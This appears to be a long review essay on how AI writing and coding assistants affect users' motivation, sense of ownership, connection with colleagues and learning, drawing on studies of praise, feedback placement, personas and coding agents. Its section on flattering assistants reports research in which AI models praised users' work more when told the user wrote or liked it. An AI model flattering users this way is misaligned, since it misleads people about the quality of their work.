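Positive feedback raised interest on average in the 1999 meta-analysis by Deci and colleagues, but the way people give praise can reverse the effect. In an experiment described by Henderlong and Lepper (2002) in *The Effects of Praise on Children’s Intrinsic Motivation*, children who received rather controlling praise for word-search puzzles ended up less interested in the puzzles than children who got no feedback. According to Haimovitz and Corpus (2011), learners also seek more challenges and cope better with setbacks after praise for their effort or strategy than after praise for their ability, though most of this research involved children.

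### When feedback lowers performance

Feedback often fails to improve people's work. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, a 1996 meta-analysis by Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi, pooled 607 comparisons between people who received feedback and people who didn't. Feedback improved performance on average (d = 0.41) but lowered it in more than a third of the comparisons. Neither chance nor whether the feedback was positive or negative could explain this result.

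Kluger and DeNisi (1998), in *Feedback Interventions*, suggest that the effect of feedback depends on where it directs people's attention. A comment about the task helps them see the gap between their work and their goal. A comment that makes them think about themselves takes attention away from the work and may upset them. Consistent with this, feedback had weaker effects on performance when it included praise or destructive criticism. It also helped less when the task was complex or unfamiliar, so the people who most needed it probably benefited least.

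This is compatible with the finding that praise raises interest, because the two meta-analyses measured different things. A student who feels good about a puzzle may spend longer on it without solving it any faster. Similarly, a comment can improve a user's motivation without improving the text, or the reverse.

Kluger and DeNisi's main practical advice is to tie feedback to goals the person already has. They call their explanation an initial one, and their studies predate AI assistants. A comment's effect may also depend on whether people believe it comes from a person.

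### A tool modelled on writing tutors

Many American universities run writing centres, where tutors discuss students' drafts with them. In the 1940s these centres mostly corrected papers, but from the 1980s they focused on helping students revise their own work. Liu, Gallagher and colleagues interviewed ten tutors for *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (2026) and built an AI tool, Writor, based on their methods. One tutor never suggested more than four words in a row to a student, because students tended to adopt any full sentence they heard.

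Writor works as follows.

1. The writer describes the task, the likely readers and what they want to improve. Writor suggests five goals, and the writer chooses among them or adds others.
2. Writor looks for sentences that fall short of those goals and selects at most five. It concentrates on larger matters such as the argument and its organisation.
3. For each sentence, it either describes how a reader might react or offers an example or analogy. The example can be on another subject, so that the writer can't simply copy it.
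4. Its instructions tell it to be encouraging, to end each criticism with an open question, and never to supply text that the writer could paste in.

The AI tool gives three pieces of praise, each attached to a particular sentence. In an essay on Edith Wharton's *The Age of Innocence*, for instance, it praised a sentence that "effectively unpacks complex ideas about societal constraints". It called another sentence "somewhat vague" from a reader's perspective and added, "Consider refining it to clearly state your main thesis". The researchers' check classified this criticism as non-directive, but it didn't end with a question, and a student could easily read it as an instruction.

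Thirty people who teach writing, tutor it or develop AI writing tools then tried Writor. Of six aspects of feedback quality, they rated its balance of praise and criticism highest, at 3.84 out of 5, and its specificity lowest. Their ratings of overall helpfulness averaged only 3.00. They generally considered the feedback better than that of ordinary chatbots but worse than that of instructors or writing centres. These comparisons relied on memory, since nobody used another tool in the study. Only eight of the 30 uploaded their own writing, and no students took part, so the ratings are weak evidence of how writers feel when they get such comments on a draft they care about.

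Writor mostly followed its rule against supplying text. Of the 25 people who answered a question about this, 21 said they had received nothing they could copy. The other four had 94 exchanges with Writor in total, and the researchers found usable text in five of those exchanges.

It was harder to decide how specific the comments should be. In interviews, two people found some comments too general and three found them too specific. One "would feel pressured" to make a change because Writor had highlighted the sentence and commented on it in such detail. The more exactly a comment describes the fix, the less the writer has to decide. Amina may not know what to add in response to "This needs evidence," but "Put the number of weekday passengers in the second sentence" leaves her nothing to decide.

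Liu, Gallagher and colleagues suggest a slider that lets writers set how detailed the feedback is. It may also help to identify the specific problem and let the writer decide how to fix it: "The second sentence says many people use the bus, but not how many." Kluger and DeNisi found no consistent support for the idea that more specific feedback works better, so designers have little reason to make every comment as detailed as possible.

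### Comments attached to the text

Writor puts its comments beside the sentences they concern, whereas most chatbots answer in a separate panel. *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) compared the two arrangements by having 22 university students use Microsoft Word to revise four sample essays from an American college entrance test, with eight minutes for each. For two essays, the AI gave feedback in a chat panel, in replies that averaged 302 words. For the other two, it attached comments to particular passages, typically 14 or 15 comments of about 29 words each.

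| Measure | Chat panel | Attached comments |
|---|---|---|
| Felt like the main contributor to the revision | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Felt they had contributed substantially | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Felt in control | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Thought their name should appear as reviewer | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Felt responsible for at least part of the text | 3.0 | 4.0 (not significant) |
| Words per paste, when correcting language | 199 | 35 |
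| Words per paste, when improving structure | 186 | 69 |
| Mental demand (0–100) | 51.8 | 80.7 |
| Effort (0–100) | 41.4 | 73.0 |

When using the chat panel, one student "just copy-pasted the whole revised essay" after reading it over, but the comments made the same student think about each change. The comments took far more effort but weren't noticeably more frustrating. Lou and colleagues consider the extra effort useful because it kept the students engaged.

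The position of the comments probably explains only part of the result. The chat panel offered long passages ready to paste, while the comments proposed one small change at a time, so the experiment also compared rewriting with commenting. A chatbot that didn't rewrite text might achieve much of the same gain. The students were revising strangers' essays, so their answers concern ownership of a revision rather than of a text they had written. Lou and colleagues conclude that the revisions were of similar quality either way, but report no quality scores.

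### Flattering and objective assistants

An assistant can leave all the writing to the user and still mislead them about how good it is. Researchers call an AI's tendency to flatter and agree with users sycophancy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) created four assistants by giving GPT-5.4-mini different instructions. The objective assistant put accuracy before agreement and skipped unnecessary praise. The softly flattering one affirmed the user first and raised any concern gently. The strongly flattering one never contradicted the user. The ordinary one had no instructions about its manner.

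In the writing experiment, 198 people each wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They drafted each email alone, got feedback from one of the assistants at least twice, and revised it themselves. The assistants were not allowed to rewrite the emails. Another AI model, which was not told which assistant each writer had used, then graded the drafts from 0 to 5.

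| Assistant | Words added | Average gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 14.65 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary | 8.88 | 0.29 |
| Softly flattering | 6.69 | 0.32 |
| Strongly flattering | 8.78 | 0.24 |

People added about eight more words after objective feedback than after softly flattering feedback, a significant difference, but the final emails showed no detectable difference in quality. The task may have been too easy to show a benefit, since 64% of the writers rated their English as advanced and a complaint about headphones needs little argument. Still, based on the estimates, objective feedback is unlikely to have improved these emails by more than about 0.2 points compared with the ordinary assistant's feedback.

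Naveed and Fain collected ratings of the assistants in a separate experiment, where 200 other people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. The table shows how much higher participants rated each of the other assistants than the objective one on five-point scales, after statistical adjustment.

| Assistant | Respect | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
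| Ordinary | +0.78 | +0.64 | +0.52 |
| Softly flattering | +0.71 | +0.47 | not given |
| Strongly flattering | +0.81 | +0.52 | not given |

The objective assistant's average ratings were still above the scale's midpoint, at 3.66 for respect, 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust. People did not rate either flattering assistant significantly higher than the ordinary one.

These ratings may not carry over to writing, because people who ask for comments on a draft expect criticism, while people explaining their views on the working week may not. The instructions also changed the assistant's tone along with how much it agreed, as Naveed and Fain acknowledge, so people may have disliked the objective assistant's bluntness more than its honesty. Nobody tested an assistant that was both warm and accurate, which most designers would presumably want.

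The ordinary assistant probably did as well as the flattering ones because it was already flattering. Naveed and Fain had each assistant comment on the same arguments, mathematical work and poems with and without a remark from the user. When the user said they wrote the piece, the ordinary assistant's feedback became more positive in 79.5% of the cases where a judge saw a difference. When the user said they really liked it, the figure was 94.7%. An assistant that ignored such remarks would score about 50%. The objective assistant was swayed less, at 64.4% and 65.2%.

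A product team that relied on satisfaction scores would therefore have reason to drop the objective assistant, although its users' emails were no worse. According to Kluger and DeNisi, an influential 1956 review made a similar mistake by treating people's liking for feedback as evidence that it improves their performance.

### Praise the user hasn't earned

In principle, false praise could support a user's sense of competence if the user believes it. Adults often do, because they have trouble detecting flattery aimed at themselves, according to studies that Henderlong and Lepper cite. If an assistant calls a muddled paragraph brilliant, a user may feel like a better writer for a while and keep writing.

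But this gain seems unlikely to last. She can't tell from the compliment what to do again, and if a councillor strongly criticizes the paragraph at the meeting, she will have less reason to believe the next compliment. If she notices that the assistant praises whatever she says she likes, she will learn nothing from its praise, even when she has written something good.

Praising minor achievements can also suggest low expectations. In experiments by Wulf-Uwe Meyer and colleagues, two people took an ability test and then both solved a task correctly. The teachers praised one and told the other only that the answer was right. The praised person typically concluded that they had done badly on the test. Henderlong and Lepper doubt that this happens much in ordinary classrooms, where two students rarely perform identically and get different feedback side by side. The effect may be even weaker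 with an assistant, which usually comments on one person's work in private, but a user who is told "Fantastic!" for correcting a comma could well find it patronising.

AFT's *How Praise Can Motivate—or Stifle*, an article for teachers, advises against praise that is untruthful, unearned or meant to control behaviour. The advice is sensible, but researchers have hardly tested how perceived sincerity changes the effect of praise on motivation, so the case against unearned praise depends more on reasoning than on experiments.

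Specific praise is easier to check, because the user can look at the sentence it refers to, but it may still be undeserved. In its developers' tests, Writor produced exactly three pieces of praise per essay on every run, so a poor draft would get as many as a good one. An assistant should be free to give one compliment or none.

### One weak paragraph, four responses

Amina has asked for comments on this paragraph, so the assistant isn't offering unrequested criticism:

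> The council says the night bus is too expensive, but the council wastes money on all sorts of things. Loads of people rely on this bus. One night in January it didn't come, and I walked home from the hospital at 4 a.m. with my keys in my hand. Money isn't everything.

The description of the walk home is vivid. But she doesn't answer the point about cost in the paragraph, and "loads of people" is vague when she already has the passenger figures.

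The assistant could rewrite it as "While the council cites rising costs, the night bus remains a lifeline for hundreds of essential workers." This is the smoothest version, and AI drafts scored highest in Gero and colleagues' experiment, but they also reduced the sense of ownership most. The students in Lou and colleagues' experiment felt much less like the main contributor when they could paste in long passages. The rewrite also leaves out the keys and adds an unsupported "hundreds", which Amina would have to defend. It would suit her only if she cared about the result and not about whose work it was.

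The assistant could give her a list of orders: "Delete the first sentence. Add the passenger figures. Start with the walk. Cut the last line." All four changes might improve the paragraph, and she might be grateful for them if her deadline were ten minutes away. When she has more time, orders are a worse choice, because this sort of feedback reduced motivation in Ryan's experiment and because it leaves her only to carry out the assistant's decisions. Giving reasons for the changes would make the feedback less controlling, because she could judge whether she agreed.

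General praise, such as "What a powerful, heartfelt paragraph!", would probably please her, given how well people rated the flattering assistants. But she wouldn't learn from it that the keys make the paragraph work, and it would hide the gap that a councillor is most likely to attack. Writers who got softly flattering feedback also added the fewest words, and her paragraph needs an addition.

The evidence best supports pairing a specific observation with a question: "The keys in your hand let a reader picture that walk. The council's point about cost still has no answer, though. What would you say to a councillor who raised it?" The praise names something the writer did and can do again. The criticism concerns the paragraph rather than her ability, and it relates to her goal of persuading the council. The assistant should attach the criticism to the sentence about cost, where she can address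 or dismiss it.

Amina needs longer to act on this response than on the others, and the professionals who tried Writor found similar comments only somewhat helpful. No experiment has compared these four responses directly. If Amina replies that she doesn't know what to tell the councillor, another open question would probably frustrate her. The assistant could instead point her to the passenger figures she has already read and let her write the sentence.

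## Deciding how far the assistant should act like a colleague

Without an assistant, Amina might have shown her paragraph to Grace, who works on the same ward and takes the same bus. Grace might not have noticed that it doesn't answer the council's point about cost. But she would have remembered the January night when the bus didn't come, and Amina would have known that someone else cared how the article turned out.

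That knowledge is part of relatedness. An assistant could try to supply some of it by being warm and personal, or it could stick to the text and leave room for Grace. It could also displace her without anyone intending it, because it answers immediately.

### The same feedback under two labels

Morris and Maes tested whether people work differently when they think a person is reading their work. They had 148 people with little or no programming experience learn to make pictures with code. After each of four modules, participants submitted a program and received comments on it. The same language model wrote all the comments from the same instructions.

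One group knew that the comments came from an AI and got them after 5 seconds. A second group also knew this but waited 60 seconds. The third group waited 60 seconds too, but Morris and Maes told them that a human teaching assistant had written the comments. People normally wait longer for a human, so without the matched delay, the comparison would have mixed the effect of the source with the effect of waiting. Among people who knew the comments came from an AI, those who waited longer wrote more complex programs (d = 0.55).

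After the tutorial, 23 of the 50 people in the third group said they hadn't believed the assistant was human. Morris and Maes excluded them from the planned analysis. The remaining 27 spent an average of 948 seconds on each module, compared with 741 among people who had waited equally long for AI comments (d = 0.61, p = .013). The difference did not meet the .01 significance threshold that Morris and Maes had set in advance because they were testing five outcomes. The 27 people's programs were not significantly longer or more complex.

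In an exploratory analysis, the 23 disbelievers wrote shorter and simpler programs than people who knew they were getting delayed AI comments (d = 0.82 and 0.77) and spent less time on them (d = 0.70). They also reported the least interest in the tasks, averaging 3.83 out of 5, compared with 4.52 for the believers and 4.22 and 4.37 for the two AI groups. The study measured interest with a single question.

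Morris and Maes suggest that people who sense a pretence withdraw their effort. That is plausible, but enjoying the tutorial may also have made people readier to believe that a person had been reading their code. Believers and disbelievers had similar programming experience and opinions of AI, but the comparison didn't cover how keen or patient they were.

The gain among believers and the loss among disbelievers also nearly cancel out. Weighted by group size, the average effect on time is (27 × 0.61 − 23 × 0.70) ÷ 50, or about 0.01. This rough calculation suggests that the human label made almost no difference to time on average. Morris and Maes randomly assigned the label but not the belief, so the average is safer to rely on than the separate results for believers and disbelievers.

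A designer therefore has little to gain from passing an assistant off as a person, and may lose the users who see through it. Teachers who send AI-written comments under their own names run the same risk. Morris and Maes recommend labeling the assistant as AI wherever people would doubt a label saying it was human. An honest label matters even where people would believe a false one, because they would still be deceived.

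Labels that credit both a human and an AI don't seem to make advice feel much more empathic than labels that credit only an AI. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people found advice more empathic when they thought it came from a human than when they thought it came from an AI (d = 0.27), and the label "human + AI" did no better than "AI". In an experiment in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, replies presented as human seemed less empathic the more readers suspected that an AI had edited them. A label such as "Checked by our team" should appear only when it is true, and even then it may not make users feel that anyone cares.

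### Liking a tutor without feeling cared for

Vu and colleagues used the opposite deception, with a human tutor who sometimes posed as an AI. The students had to explain in plain English what short pieces of Python code did. The table gives their median scores.

| Measure (maximum score) | Tutor presented as human | Tutor presented as AI | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for autonomy (36) | 29 | 27 | .079 |
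| Competence (12) | 10 | 10 | .805 |
| Relatedness (24) | 19 | 16 | .038 |
| Enjoyment (12) | 11 | 10 | .048 |

With four tests, a p-value had to fall below .0125 to count as significant, and none did. The scores still fit what the students said in interviews. They felt equally capable with both tutors, so hints apparently support competence whoever gives them. The statement "The tutor cares about me" showed one of the largest gaps in relatedness. The small gap in autonomy came partly from "I feel understood by the tutor", which arguably also measures relatedness.

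Eleven students doubted that an AI could care, and small social touches sometimes strengthened those doubts. When the supposed AI typed "haha", one student objected, "I know you're not actually laughing". But another student found "nice thinking" motivating because it meant they were on the right track, which is feedback about competence and doesn't depend on anyone's feelings.

Five students felt more pressure or anxiety with the supposed human than with the AI. One thought an AI wouldn't judge their mistakes, and another felt freer to send it several questions at once. The pressure made some students work harder, but a beginner who is afraid of looking stupid may ask an AI for help sooner than they would ask a person.

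Vu and colleagues didn't check whether students believed the labels, and several students said the human tutor sounded like an AI, so the true differences could be larger. The sessions also lasted only about half an hour, barely long enough for any tutor to start caring about a student.

### Feeling good and feeling connected

An assistant can make work more pleasant without making anyone feel closer to other people. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Participants spent one day in 2024 developing product ideas for their own business units, either alone or in online pairs of one technical and one commercial specialist. Some of the individuals and some of the pairs had a chatbot built on GPT-4, and the rest had no AI.

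Participants rated their feelings before and after the task. Positive emotion combined enthusiasm, energy and excitement, and negative emotion combined anxiety, frustration and distress. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each group's change differed from that of people who worked alone without AI.

| Arrangement | Positive emotion | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Pair without AI | +0.27 | +0.14 (not significant) |
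| Alone with AI | +0.46 | −0.23 |
| Pair with AI | +0.64 | −0.24 |

People working alone with AI gained at least as much positive emotion as pairs without it. The paper concludes that AI can fill part of the social and motivational role of a human teammate. "Motivational" seems fair, but the measures don't support "social". People can feel energetic without feeling connected to anyone, and the questionnaire had no items on whether they felt valued by, or close to, others. Pairs with AI gained the most, so a colleague may add something that AI does not, although the difference between these pairs and people working alone with AI could be due to chance.

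The AI groups may also have been excited because participants had joined a company programme for learning about generative AI, and only those who got the chatbot received an hour's training in using it. The comparison with human teamwork was also weak, since most of the pairs were strangers who met on a video call. Dell'Acqua and colleagues warn that they measured immediate reactions, not the relationships that develop in a lasting team. Procter & Gamble also made gifts to Harvard Business School, which helped fund the research.

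The experiment is still good evidence that AI can improve how a day's work feels. To find out whether AI also affects relatedness, a company would have to ask its staff how connected they feel to one another.

### When the assistant takes a colleague's place

Other people can support motivation even when they aren't in the room. Stanford News (2014) describes five experiments by the psychologists Priyanka Carr and Gregory Walton, in which people met in small groups and then worked on a puzzle alone. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Just Feeling Like Part of a Team Increases Motivation on Challenging Tasks*, the puzzle was unsolvable and people could stop whenever they liked. Those who got subtle cues that they were working on it together showed more intrinsic motivation. If Amina stops mentioning her article to Grace, she might lose some of this motivation, even if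 the assistant gives better comments than Grace would.

*AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI makes people less likely to turn to colleagues. In the study, 248 American office workers imagined preparing a presentation due that day, doing part of the work with AI in some scenarios and without it in others. They then rated how much they would value, seek and use a colleague's feedback.

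| Part of the work | Change in help-seeking with AI (1–5 scale) |
|---|---|
| Brainstorming | −0.41 |
| Getting feedback on the work | −0.26 |
| Getting reassurance | −0.17 (not significant) |
| Finding information | −0.12 (not significant) |

The average fall was small (0.24 points), and intentions in an imagined office may not match what people do in a real one. But *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), a study of real teamwork, found something similar. People paired with an AI sent fewer social and emotional messages than people paired with another person.

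Some of this loss is harmless. A colleague may be grateful not to be asked where the budget file is anymore. The loss matters more in brainstorming, because it is hard to tell when a list of AI ideas is good enough, and nobody notices that the idea a colleague would have added is missing.

Chow and colleagues also compared scenes in which the AI did the task with scenes in which it only assisted, and found no significant difference in help-seeking. So dividing the work in a way that protects users' sense of authorship may not help keep them in touch with colleagues.

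Whether colleagues could see the conversation with the AI mattered more. Help-seeking was 0.31 points lower when the conversation was private than when it was in a shared workspace. Combined with the average fall, this puts help-seeking about 0.39 points below its level without AI when the conversation is private, but only about 0.09 below when it is shared. Participants said that in a shared space they wouldn't have to explain everything from scratch, and colleagues could see that they had already tried. The scenes assumed that people would be willing to work in view of their colleagues, though, and the students who liked an AI tutor because it didn't judge them might hate working that way.

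### Persona or plain tool

A designer could respond by making the assistant itself better company. Some people seek companionship from AI. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions in which people valued AI because it was always available and never burdened by their troubles, but also worried about becoming dependent on it.

The best evidence on how a friendlier persona affects users over time comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They made five versions of one model by adjusting its internal activity. The coldest was formal and avoided any relationship, while the warmest joked and claimed to have emotions and personal experiences. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes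 every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or politics.

People rated the warmer versions 7.4 points out of 100 more engaging than the colder ones, but no more helpful. The gap in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 by the twentieth. People liked moderately warm versions best. Those who talked to the warmer versions were sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month, even though they came to feel less understood by the AI. Four weeks of conversations had no detectable benefit for their psychological or social health.

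These were conversations for their own sake, and a persona in a spreadsheet might have weaker effects. But the results give a designer little reason to build one. It would seem more appealing in a trial of a few days than it would over longer use, and users might become attached to something that doesn't help them work. The coaching persona in Zhang and colleagues' writing editor didn't prevent the loss of ownership either.

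A persona can also make it less clear whose work it is. In *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), designers and developers became uneasy when an AI felt like a teammate because, as one put it, "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore". They minded less during early exploration, when nothing was final. An assistant could therefore discuss ideas conversationally early on and use a plainer style once the user has to answer for the result.

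For most work, the assistant should probably be a plain, polite tool. It can greet Amina, use her name and point out a sentence that works, but it shouldn't tell her that it is proud of her or that it also hates waiting for buses. It should keep some warmth, since several students in Vu and colleagues' study found the supposed AI's encouragement helpful.

### When to suggest another person

An assistant that doesn't pretend to be a colleague can still remind users that they have human colleagues. Vu and colleagues recommend giving students a clear way to reach a human tutor, and a course assistant could show the tutor's name and next free hour beside the chat. Outside a course, the assistant has to judge when another person would add something that it can't.

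If Amina wants reassurance that the article doesn't make her sound foolish, the assistant can point to its strengths, but a person's answer will probably mean more because the assistant won't be in the council chamber or working with her afterwards. It can also suggest a reader when the work depends on experience the assistant lacks, such as what the ward is like when half the night shift arrives late.

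Choosing between ideas may be another good moment to involve a colleague. In a study at Procter & Gamble, each person or pair came up with five ideas and developed one. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI. Pairs with AI did no better than individuals with AI, so it may help to close the chat before asking a colleague which idea to pursue.

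Suggestions to involve another person should be specific and rare. Asking "Is there someone else who takes this bus and could read the opening?" is more useful than reminding the user after every reply that human contact matters. The suggestion should come at a natural break, such as the end of a draft, and should never replace help the assistant could give itself, such as finding Leila's three missing rows.

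The assistant can also make the request easier for the other person to answer. Chow and colleagues warn that forwarding a long AI conversation leaves a colleague to work out what the question is. They suggest having the assistant summarise the background and help the user form a clear request. Amina could send Grace the one paragraph and ask, "Is this how you remember that night?" She should write that message herself, since it may feel less personal to Grace if she suspects an AI wrote it. If Amina says she would rather not show the article to anyone until it is in the paper, the assistant should drop the subject.

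## Keeping programmers involved when AI writes the code

Many programmers no longer write most of the code they are responsible for. In late 2026 a coding agent can read a whole project, plan a change, edit dozens of files, run the tests and save the result. The programmer specifies what the software should do, reviews the agent's changes and decides whether to use them. Someone who took up programming because they liked solving problems in code may now spend the day describing problems and checking solutions.

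Having AI write the code could raise or lower a programmer's motivation. Programmers gain autonomy when they can build alone what used to need a team, but their employer may require them to use agents and expect more output in return. They get a working program quickly, but it is little evidence of their own competence. As for ownership, they keep some control through their instructions, but they put less of themselves into the code and get to know it only if they read it.

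### What programmers report

*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026) surveyed 48 people who program with AI, 33 of them software engineers. Each person rated their agreement with 26 statements on a 5-point scale, once for programming with AI and once without it. The table gives the average ratings.

| Statement | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| I have control over the design of the code | 4.54 | 3.38 |
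| I get so absorbed that time passes unnoticed | 4.25 | 3.02 |
| I talk through technical problems with colleagues | 4.00 | 3.06 |
| I lose track of what a piece of code is supposed to do | 2.85 | 3.73 |
| I switch between tasks in one session | 3.40 | 3.96 |
| I write large blocks of original code from scratch | 3.44 | 3.52 (not significant) |

The last row is odd, because AI should have reduced this activity most. Some people may have counted the AI's code as their own. Others may still type a lot of code themselves, since the survey covered "programming using AI" in general, not just agents.

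People with at least five years of experience rated programming with AI 0.64 points lower on average than programming without it, while people with less experience rated it 0.10 points lower. Experienced programmers have more to compare AI with, but they were also rating programming without AI partly from memory. The 48 people who had programmed with AI rated it 0.48 points lower than programming without it, while the nine who had never tried it expected it to be 1.27 points worse.

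Other professionals are more positive. In *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026), 42 of 57 practitioners said that AI had transformed how they develop software. They had more time for high-level design and did less repetitive work, though some found that AI made problems harder to debug.

Both reactions make sense if enjoyment depends on which work the AI takes over. Mali and colleagues describe a survey in which 481 programmers most wanted to hand over writing tests and documents, the activities they enjoyed least. The programmers most enjoyed building new features and were least willing to give that up. An agent that builds features from a one-line request therefore takes over work that many programmers would rather keep.

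Mali and colleagues also describe a study by Vella and Blincoe, who surveyed software engineers twice, six months apart. Both times, 84% said that AI had made them more productive, but the share who thought it had worsened their concentration, their mental load or the speed of feedback on their work rose from 14% to 27%. Average ratings of concentration and mental load didn't change significantly, and ratings of feedback improved. These are all surveys, so they can't show how agents affect job satisfaction, but a company that tracks only productivity could miss a decline in satisfaction.

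### Whose code it is

Some programmers try to stay in charge through spec-driven development. The programmer first writes a specification, which states what the software should do and how to check that it does. The agent then plans and writes the code. The programmer should at least feel that the specification is their own, even if the code feels like the agent's.

Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Is This Code Mine?*, studied 18 pairs of students, most of them close to graduating. Each pair had a week to build an application of at least 100,000 lines with AI agents. Agents committed 69% of the specifications, sometimes after a request as short as "you can write the spec". The typical student claimed 50% of the ideas and 20% of the code. Only 27% agreed that the code was truly theirs, and 33% said the same of the specification. More than half said they couldn't modify the code without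 the agent.

Students who had read more of the agent's code felt more ownership of it (a correlation of 0.43). Reading may well help, since knowing something well is one way people come to feel that it is theirs. But students who were more confident programmers also felt more ownership (0.57), and they may have read more because they could follow the code. Pinto and colleagues tested many correlations without correcting for multiple comparisons, so a few could be due to chance.

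Within pairs, the student who made more of the commits usually felt more ownership of the code, with a median of 3.64 out of 5 compared with 2.71 for their partner, but didn't report knowing it any better. Directing an agent can apparently increase programmers' sense of ownership without making them more familiar with the code, so an ownership questionnaire can't show whether they understand the code they are about to release.

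The assignment strongly encouraged delegation. Only three pairs reached 100,000 lines, and all three did so by generating code that the application never used. In one case, the agent suggested this. Students with a more sensible target might have read more of the code and felt differently.

Bergh, Tag and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, had 55 students solve three small programming problems with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. Students who used ChatGPT scored higher on the problems (89% against 69%) but remembered less about them two days later (39% against 52%). They considered 45% of the submitted code their own, against 81% for those who used web search. As with Zwingmann and colleagues' journalists, part of that gap may exist because students accurately reported who did the work.

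Programmers may still accept responsibility for code that doesn't feel like theirs, even if they couldn't change it themselves. *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (Camargo, 2026) describes a study of 30 people in which code felt less like their own as the AI contributed more, but their willingness to answer for it changed comparatively little. Of the 17 students in Pinto and colleagues' survey who felt responsible for defects in their code, six couldn't have changed it without the agent. Developers interviewed for *Beyond the Commit* (2026) valued knowing their code because they could fix it faster when something broke.

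People may also come to attribute ownership to whoever sets the aim and guides the work, rather than to whoever writes the code. Participants in *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025) took this view, as did many of Pinto and colleagues' students, one of whom called the AI "the bricklayer". But one student who claimed 70% of the ideas had let the agent write every specification and had read none of the code. It is hard to say what this student controlled beyond the initial request.

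### Why delegated work felt empty

In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026) followed 43 students at the University of Victoria in Canada through a semester-long software architecture course. Teams of four or five designed and built a web application, and their teachers encouraged them to use AI. The researchers surveyed the students three times and then held four focus groups, each with two teams.

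In one group, a student said that "prompting for four months is, like, pointless." Another felt "very emotionally disconnected from the work" and took no pride in it. A third agreed that it felt empty. One participant said the excitement came from "magic, make me this code", without any sense that they could create the thing themselves.

Many of the students had started out keen to learn, and one was more motivated because the course allowed AI. But 20 of the 43 had no experience of web development, and the first deadlines were tight. AI got their projects running but left them with code they couldn't follow. When it failed, they asked the AI for a fix, got a new error and asked again. One student checked a doubtful answer by asking a different AI model. Cassee and colleagues call this surrendering judgment, because the students had stopped evaluating what the AI produced.

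Cassee and colleagues explain the emptiness with self-determination theory. The deadlines undermined students' autonomy by leaving them little say in how they worked. Working beside an AI that seemed to know more than they did undermined their sense of competence. One student said that nobody in their team "felt like we knew more than the AI did". This explanation is plausible and fits the idea that delegation can be autonomous when people choose it, since these students delegated because they saw no other way to finish.

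However, Cassee and colleagues didn't measure motivation with a validated questionnaire, so they can't say how many students lost motivation or how much they lost. They chose the theory after finding the themes. Some students thought the project itself was pointless, and the bleakest remarks came from people replying to one another. Answers to the closed survey questions showed little of this distress. After each half of the project, almost everyone said AI had saved time or helped them reach their goals.

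Some students went back to judging the AI's work for themselves. One team had accepted whatever the AI produced until the project "failed spectacularly" just before a deadline. They could tell that the AI handled their framework badly only after all of them had spent three hours watching tutorials on it. Other students asked the AI for a plan and edited it before it wrote any code, or had it work in steps small enough to test. Some asked it to explain each step. One student ended up "wanting to write more of the code by my own hands".

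Their teachers had meanwhile relaxed the deadlines and added a lecture and a lab on working with AI. One student said the lighter workload left time to research things instead of asking the AI to do them. The students were also getting better at web development, so the study can't separate the effects of time, teaching and experience. But tips on prompting probably wouldn't have been enough, since students who knew the AI could be wrong still couldn't spot its mistakes until they had learned more.

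### Learning a library with AI

An experiment shows that programmers can easily finish a task without gaining that knowledge. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio. Half had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions, while the others had only instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on concepts, reading code and finding errors.

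Programmers who used AI averaged 50% on a quiz, compared with 67% for those who worked without it (d = 0.74, P = 0.01), according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. During the coding tasks, the typical programmer without AI ran into three errors and had to work out what caused them, while the typical AI user ran into one. AI users weren't significantly faster overall, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions.

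Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| Way of using AI | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
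| Began with questions, then handed everything over | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI check or fix the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, close to the score of people without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. Handing everything over to the AI saved roughly three and a half minutes over working without it.

These groups are tiny. People also chose their own way of working, so the developers in the top rows may have been more curious or capable to begin with. Still, the table suggests that who types the code matters less than whether the person tries to understand it. People who retyped the AI's code scored no better than those who pasted it.

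Both groups said they enjoyed the tasks, even though the AI users learned less. But some AI users commented that they had been "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than a chat assistant does, because agents require even less of the user, but they didn't test an agent. How much the lost learning matters also depends on the job, since a developer who will use Trio once may not mind forgetting it.

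### Roles and personality

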